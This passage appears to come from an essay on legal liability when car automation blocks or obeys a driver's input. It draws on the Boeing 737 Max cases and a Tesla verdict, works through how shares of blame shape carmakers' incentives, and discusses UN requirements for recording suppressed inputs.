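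Suppose a driver presses the accelerator to get out of a lorry's path, the car withholds power, and the lorry hits it. The driver would have to show that the car withheld power because of a defect and that accelerating would have prevented the collision. Withholding power because of a shadow looks like a design defect. A limit that works sensibly in nearly all cases is harder to prove defective, even if it was wrong in this one. If the maker never told the driver about the limit, the driver could have a separate claim for failure to warn.

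Blocking the driver's input weakens the maker's usual defence, because a company can't easily blame the driver for failing to accelerate when its own software prevented it. The driver might still share the blame for getting into the situation, for example by pulling out without looking.

The 737 Max is a clear case of a manufacturer paying for automation that resisted its operators. A Boeing lawyer told a court that the company had accepted responsibility because the design of its flight software contributed to the crashes, Fortune (2025) reported. In a court filing on the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Boeing admitted that it had produced an aircraft with an unsafe condition that helped cause the deaths, and agreed that the pilots were not at fault, according to AviationPros. Juries have since awarded $28.45 million and $49.5 million to two victims' families, Fortune (2026) reported.

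Boeing had already accepted liability, so those juries decided only the amount of damages. The cases therefore don't establish a rule that whoever blocks an input must pay for the result, but they do show how hard it is to blame operators who were trying to override the machine. Boeing's software was badly designed, so a carmaker with a well-tested limit on driver input would be in a stronger position.

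Obeying the driver doesn't fully protect the maker either. The Key Largo jury put a third of the fault on Tesla, though the appeal is still pending. Marquette University Law School notes that it is unsettled whether the law should treat such deaths as caused by automation or by negligent driving.

How courts divide the blame will affect which limits carmakers are willing to build. Suppose a cap on acceleration would prevent ten crashes and cause one equally serious crash, so that it is plainly worth having. Suppose also that the maker pays the full cost of the crash the cap causes. If the maker pays a third of the cost of crashes in which the car obeyed the driver, the cap saves it the cost of about 2.3 crashes overall. If it pays only 5 per cent, the cap leaves it worse off by the cost of half a crash. The break-even share is 10 per cent. Below that, a company that wanted only to minimise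 its legal bills would let drivers have the last word even where refusing would save lives.

Regulators can change that calculation by requiring a particular limit and testing it, as the UN has begun to do for pedal errors at parking speeds. Compliance may not protect a company from every lawsuit, but it would give courts a standard for judging a car's refusal to obey. Courts would also need to know what the driver asked for and what the car did instead. The UN requires Level 3 cars to record this when they suppress a driver's input, and the record would be just as useful at Level 2, where the driver is still the first person blamed.
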